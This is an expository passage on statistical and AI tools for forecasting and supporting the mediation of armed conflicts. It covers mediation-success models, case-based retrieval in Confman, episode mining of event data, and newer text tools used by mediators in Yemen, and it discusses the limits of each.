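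The results are more informative for the 106 records in which mediation took place, of which 61 were successes and 45 were failures. The model classified 58 correctly, three fewer than always predicting success would have. It predicted success for 63 of the 106 and was right about 38 of them, or 60%, barely above the overall success rate of 58%. The model seems to have predicted success wherever it expected mediation, since the numbers for the two predictions match exactly. A simpler model, which predicted success in a single step, also classified 58 correctly.

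Only about 42% of mediations in the training years had succeeded, and nobody in 1992 could have known that success would become the more common outcome. A forecaster who relied on that record and always predicted failure would have been right in 45 of the 106 cases. The model did better than this simple rule, partly because it gave mediation a higher probability of success in conflicts after the Cold War, an effect it had to estimate from only the last few training years.

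Clayton and Gleditsch also measured how well the model ranks cases. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the outcome in question than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.849 for whether mediation occurs and 0.723 for whether it succeeds. The second figure suggests that the predictors carry some information about success, but it rose when they removed any one of the eight, so it is hard to tell an adviser which predictors to watch.

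Their explanation is that conditions such as rebel strength affect whether the parties are willing to talk, while success depends more on hidden intentions and on what the mediator does. Syria illustrates both this and the problem of defining success. Based on conditions at the start of the war in 2011, the model estimated an 11% chance of mediation that year and about a 50% chance of success if mediation occurred. Kofi Annan began mediating for the United Nations in March 2012. He secured a ceasefire and a partial agreement on how to proceed, which could count as a success under their coding, but the agreement soon broke down.

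Clayton and Gleditsch thought that more frequent data, such as daily news reports, might improve predictions of success. Ruhe (2015) argued in *Anticipating mediation with disaggregated conflict dynamics* that a conflict's recent history is a good predictor of when mediation will begin in low-intensity conflicts, but this again concerns whether mediation occurs, not whether it succeeds.

In the more recent *Forecasting Peace Agreement Content*, Dankenbring and Ruhe (2026) predicted which provisions peace agreements would contain. They used 543 records, each covering two opponents in a three-month period in which they signed at least one agreement. The predictions were based on information about the previous three months, such as how far from the capital the fighting took place. Their models predicted provisions to merge rebel and government forces with AUCs between 0.76 and 0.80. Simple linear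 models did about as well as more flexible machine learning methods, similar to the results in Vienna two decades earlier.

These scores apply only when the parties sign an agreement, so they do not help predict whether talks will fail. Dankenbring and Ruhe also split their records at random, so the same two opponents can appear in both the training and the test data. Still, the content of an agreement may be a more useful outcome to predict than the yes-or-no success recorded in many mediation studies. According to the German Research Foundation (DFG), their wider project found that the parties' readiness to compromise, estimated from an agreement's provisions, predicts how intense the conflict will be after partial or comprehensive agreements, but not after agreements that only prepare for negotiations.

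## Finding similar crises and recurring sequences of events

The Vienna group used case-based reasoning in software that finds past crises similar to a current one and shows what people did about them. A diplomat in the middle of a crisis may prefer this to a decision tree, which condenses hundreds of past attempts into a few questions. In a separate study, the group searched event data for recurring sequences, such as an accusation followed by a threat.

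### From a past case to a proposal

In *Case-Based Reasoning*, Aamodt and Plaza (1994) give the example of a doctor whose patient reminds him of another he treated two weeks earlier. He uses the earlier diagnosis and treatment for the new patient, which is sensible if the two share important symptoms rather than something irrelevant like hair colour. A case-based program has to describe the current problem, find a similar past case, use it to suggest a solution, evaluate that solution and store the experience for next time. It should also store failures and the reasons for them. According to Aamodt and Plaza, the first program that might be called a case-based reasoner was Janet Kolodner's CYRUS, which answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State.

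Suppose an envoy from a regional organisation settled a border dispute similar to a new one, but the two sides in the new dispute have no such organisation in common. Adapting the old solution means finding a substitute, perhaps a neighbouring government. Whether the substitute would work depends on why the envoy succeeded. If he succeeded because both sides trusted him, a trusted neighbour might do as well, but if he succeeded because his organisation could threaten sanctions, a neighbour without that power probably would not.

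Aamodt and Plaza regard this ability to modify an old solution and the use of general background knowledge as typical of case-based reasoning. They distinguish it from instance-based reasoning, which compares simple lists of values and needs many cases to make up for its lack of background knowledge. A row in a conflict database is close to such a list. It can record that an envoy succeeded but little about why, so a program that has only these rows can retrieve precedents but has little information for adapting them.

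Johann Petrak completed version 1.0 of the group's program, VIE-CBR, in 1994 and an object-oriented version, VIE-CBR2, in 1995 for his diploma thesis. *The potential contribution of AI to the avoidance of crises and wars* (Petrak, Trappl and Fürnkranz, 1994) applied case-based reasoning to KOSIMO, where the closest match to a tense border dispute may be one that never became a war. But matching whole conflicts gives little guidance on which of many diplomatic efforts made the difference. Confman is better suited to that question.

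### How the weights choose the precedent

A program needs a measure of similarity before it can retrieve anything. A simple one scores two cases between 0 and 1 on each variable and takes a weighted average:

S = Σ w_i s_i

Here s_i is the score on variable i and w_i is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1.

Suppose a new crisis concerns territory, has involved 10 months of fighting, and is between equally powerful states. The database contains two earlier disputes, P and Q. The score for the issue is 1 if it is the same and 0 if it is different. The score for duration starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 for every six months of difference. Power disparity runs from 1 (equal) to 5 (very unequal), and each step of difference costs 0.25. The scores are in brackets:

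| | New crisis | Dispute P | Dispute Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main issue | Territory | Territory (1.00) | Ideology (0.00) |
| Months of fighting | 10 | 46 (0.40) | 16 (0.90) |
| Power disparity | 1 | 4 (0.25) | 1 (1.00) |
| **Similarity with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2** | | **0.73** | **0.38** |
| **Similarity with weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4** | | **0.46** | **0.76** |
| What succeeded | | Regional mediation | Direct talks |

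An adviser who thinks the issue in dispute matters most would retrieve precedent P and might propose a regional mediator. Another adviser, who puts more weight on duration and power, would retrieve precedent Q and might propose direct talks. If duration and power are weighted equally, P becomes the preferred precedent once the issue's weight passes about 38%. Nothing in the two disputes shows whether the correct weight is 30% or 50%.

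Political scientists could set the weights from their knowledge of past conflicts. A program could also learn them by giving more weight to variables that separate past successes from failures but, like a decision tree, it would risk fitting chance patterns. Giving every variable the same weight does not avoid the problem, because if only 10 of Confman's 218 variables mattered, they would together determine less than 5% of the score.

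Duration is also hard to compare, because the new crisis has lasted 10 months so far, whereas the figures for P and Q are final. A program that compares the two will tend to retrieve wars that ended quickly. These may have been easier to settle, so the adviser could be too optimistic. It would be fairer to compare the new crisis with the tenth month of each earlier war, including those that lasted years.

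### The Confman interface

The group later began building an interface to Confman for political scientists, students and decision-makers. As OFAI describes it, a decision-maker enters the current crisis and receives the five most similar cases. The user can see which conflict management attempts succeeded in those cases, look for differences and adapt their own measures. Leaving the adaptation to the user seems sensible, since the user may know things that the database probably doesn't record, such as why an envoy was trusted.

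Trappl mentions two interfaces in his introduction to the 2006 book. One helps decision-makers find the methods most likely to succeed. The other helps them assess the risk that a crisis will escalate, so that they can prepare humanitarian aid more efficiently. The second task is easier in one respect because it requires only a forecast, not advice on how to mediate.

Five cases are very few for judging what works. A method that succeeds only 40% of the time has about a 32% chance of succeeding in at least three of five unrelated cases. The five cases may also be related. If the program compares individual attempts, all five could come from the same war, and the adviser could mistake one precedent for five. Limiting the list to one attempt per conflict would avoid this.

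A short list of cases still has an advantage over a predicted probability because people can argue with the list. For example, a regional specialist may know that one of five listed ceasefires held only because a neighbouring army had moved in, and cross it off.

OFAI wrote that the interface still needed several improvements, and that domain experts would then have to test its usefulness before the group could offer it more widely. At that point, OFAI's evidence of its usefulness was that "at least political scientists seem to like it". Trappl's mention of a second interface may mean that development continued, but neither he nor OFAI says whether experts tested it or whether anyone used it in a real crisis.

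In a simple test, mediators could receive descriptions of past crises with the names and outcomes removed, and specialists could judge whether the mediators who used the interface proposed better plans than those who did not. The specialists could also rate a mix of retrieved and randomly chosen precedents without knowing which were which.

### How episode mining works

Two crises over the same issue, with the same balance of power, can develop differently. Threats may lead to talks in one crisis, for example, but follow the breakdown of talks in another. Comparing fixed variables can miss this difference, whereas the dated records in KEDS preserve the order of events. Kovar and colleagues used these records to look for recurring sequences in the Persian Gulf region, extending an algorithm by the computer scientists Heikki Mannila and Hannu Toivonen.

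The method was developed for telephone networks, which can produce thousands of alarms a day, to help engineers identify the ones that signal a serious fault. *Discovery of Frequent Episodes in Event Sequences* (Mannila, Toivonen and Verkamo, 1997) defines an episode as a set of events that occur close together. The events must occur in a given order in a serial episode, but can occur in any order in a parallel one. Other events may come in between, which is useful for studying diplomacy because news about one dispute is always mixed with news about others.

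The researcher decides how close together the events must be by choosing the width of a time window. The program moves this window along the record one step at a time. With a seven-day window, it looks at days 1 to 7, then days 2 to 8, and so on. It also includes windows that only partly overlap the beginning or end of the record, so 194 days produce 200 windows. The frequency of an episode is the share of windows that contain it, and an episode counts as frequent if this share reaches a threshold the researcher sets.

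Frequent episodes can then be turned into rules. The confidence of the rule "if A, then B" is the number of windows in which B follows A, divided by the number that contain A. Suppose A, an accusation by one government against another, occurs in 40 windows, and B, an official visit, follows it in 24 of them. The rule then has a confidence of 60%.

The rule gives little warning of a visit if visits occur in half of all windows anyway. About 20 of the 40 windows with an accusation would then contain a visit even if the two were unrelated, only four fewer than the actual number. The same 60% would be far more interesting if visits occurred in just 10% of all windows. The comparison is rough because the rule counts only visits that come after the accusation, whereas the overall figure counts visits at any point in the window. A stricter check would measure how often a visit follows a randomly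 chosen day.

Counting windows also exaggerates the amount of evidence. A single accusation lies in seven overlapping windows, so 40 windows may contain as few as six accusations. If a visit came the day after four of them, each of those pairs would lie in six windows, or 24 in all. The 60% could therefore come from four accusations out of six. Mannila and colleagues also describe an alternative method that looks for minimal occurrences, the shortest stretches of time that contain an episode.

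Some rules with very high confidence would reveal only how the data were coded. KEDS records each visit twice, once as a visit and once as a reception, so a program that ignores the order of events would find that visits almost always go with receptions.

### Searching the Persian Gulf data

The number of possible episodes is enormous. Ten countries form 90 pairs of source and target, and with the 63 event categories this makes 5,670 types of event. There are about 32 million possible sequences of two such events and about 182 billion sequences of three.

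Mannila and colleagues reduce the number of sequences to check without missing any frequent episode. If "accusation, troop movement, ultimatum" is frequent, then "accusation, troop movement" is at least as frequent, because every window that contains the longer episode also contains the shorter one. The program therefore starts with single events, discards the infrequent ones and builds longer episodes only from the rest. If 200 of the 5,670 event types passed the threshold, it would have to check at most 40,000 sequences of two events instead of 32 million.

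Kovar and colleagues extended the algorithm to search for generalised episodes, which can leave some details open. An example is "one state accuses another, and the accused state then makes a threat", whichever two states are involved. Generalising combines examples from different pairs of countries when any single pair would provide too few. It also assumes that the pattern means roughly the same thing for every pair, which is doubtful if one pair are allies and another are old enemies.

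They also tried ways to simplify the search and focus it on interesting subsets of events. One could, for example, keep only events between two rival states, or only sequences that end in the use of force. In their abstract, they describe the work as a study of whether such a search can find interesting sequences. The abstract mentions qualitative and quantitative results but does not identify any pattern as a warning of war.

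The frequency threshold seriously limits the search for such a warning. Wars begin rarely, so the sequence of events before an invasion may occur only once or twice in the whole record, and the program would then discard it. A lower threshold would keep that sequence, but it would also keep many coincidental ones.

Philip Schrodt instead started from the periods of interest, which were weeks of high or low conflict. For Trappl's 2006 volume, he tried to forecast such weeks in the former Yugoslavia between January 1991 and January 1999, using events from Reuters reports. He selected sequences of 100 events that came one, three or six months before these weeks, and fitted a separate hidden Markov model to each kind. Such a model assumes that a conflict passes through unobserved stages, each with its own typical mix of events. The method assigns a new sequence to whichever model makes it more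 probable. According to Trappl, Schrodt could make the models much simpler without a marked loss of accuracy, and their predictions of high-conflict periods improved substantially.

*Predicting Intra-State Conflict Onset* also compares whole sequences, in a way that resembles case-based retrieval. It calculates the average pattern of events before periods of peace and measures how far other sequences depart from it. Its forecasts for one and two months ahead were more than 75% accurate on cases outside the training data. Always predicting peace would be 50% accurate if half the test cases were peaceful and 90% accurate if nine out of ten were, so the value of this result depends on the share of peaceful cases.

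### Newer tools for mediators

More recent tools help mediators search records of their own negotiations instead of data on other wars. *Machine Learning for Mediation in Armed Conflicts* (Arana-Catania, van Lier and Procter, 2021), an early paper on the Yemen project, describes tools that were applied to notes from 14 dialogue sessions between Yemen's main political groups. One program sorted the comments into 18 issues that the mediators had defined, so they could quickly look up, for example, what a party had said about natural resources and when. Such sorting had previously taken several researchers weeks, although the program may have been less precise. Another program compared the parties' wording to estimate how far apart they were on each issue. Those estimates were much less reliable, since varying 10% of one party's text changed the results by about as much as the parties differed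 from each other. The mediators discussed prototypes with the researchers in bi-weekly meetings, which is more contact with practitioners than OFAI reports for the Confman interface. But the researchers were still waiting for further feedback on the tools in use, and they did not test whether the tools improved the negotiations.

Miloš Strugar of the Conflux Center, which trains people who work in conflict zones, said that by August 2026 mediators were using AI to summarise documents, translate and search. He told Lucas Pretti of the Open Knowledge Foundation that he could not necessarily use an AI system's advice that something "could lead to peace" if the system did not define peace, which cultures understand differently. His co-founder Tanja Strugar warned that many datasets are mainly Western and may not be adequate for analysing conflicts elsewhere. The evidence that these tools help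 is still informal. Before designing a course on AI in conflict resolution, the two asked practitioners whether they used AI and found it useful, and they hoped course participants would assess different systems for their own work.
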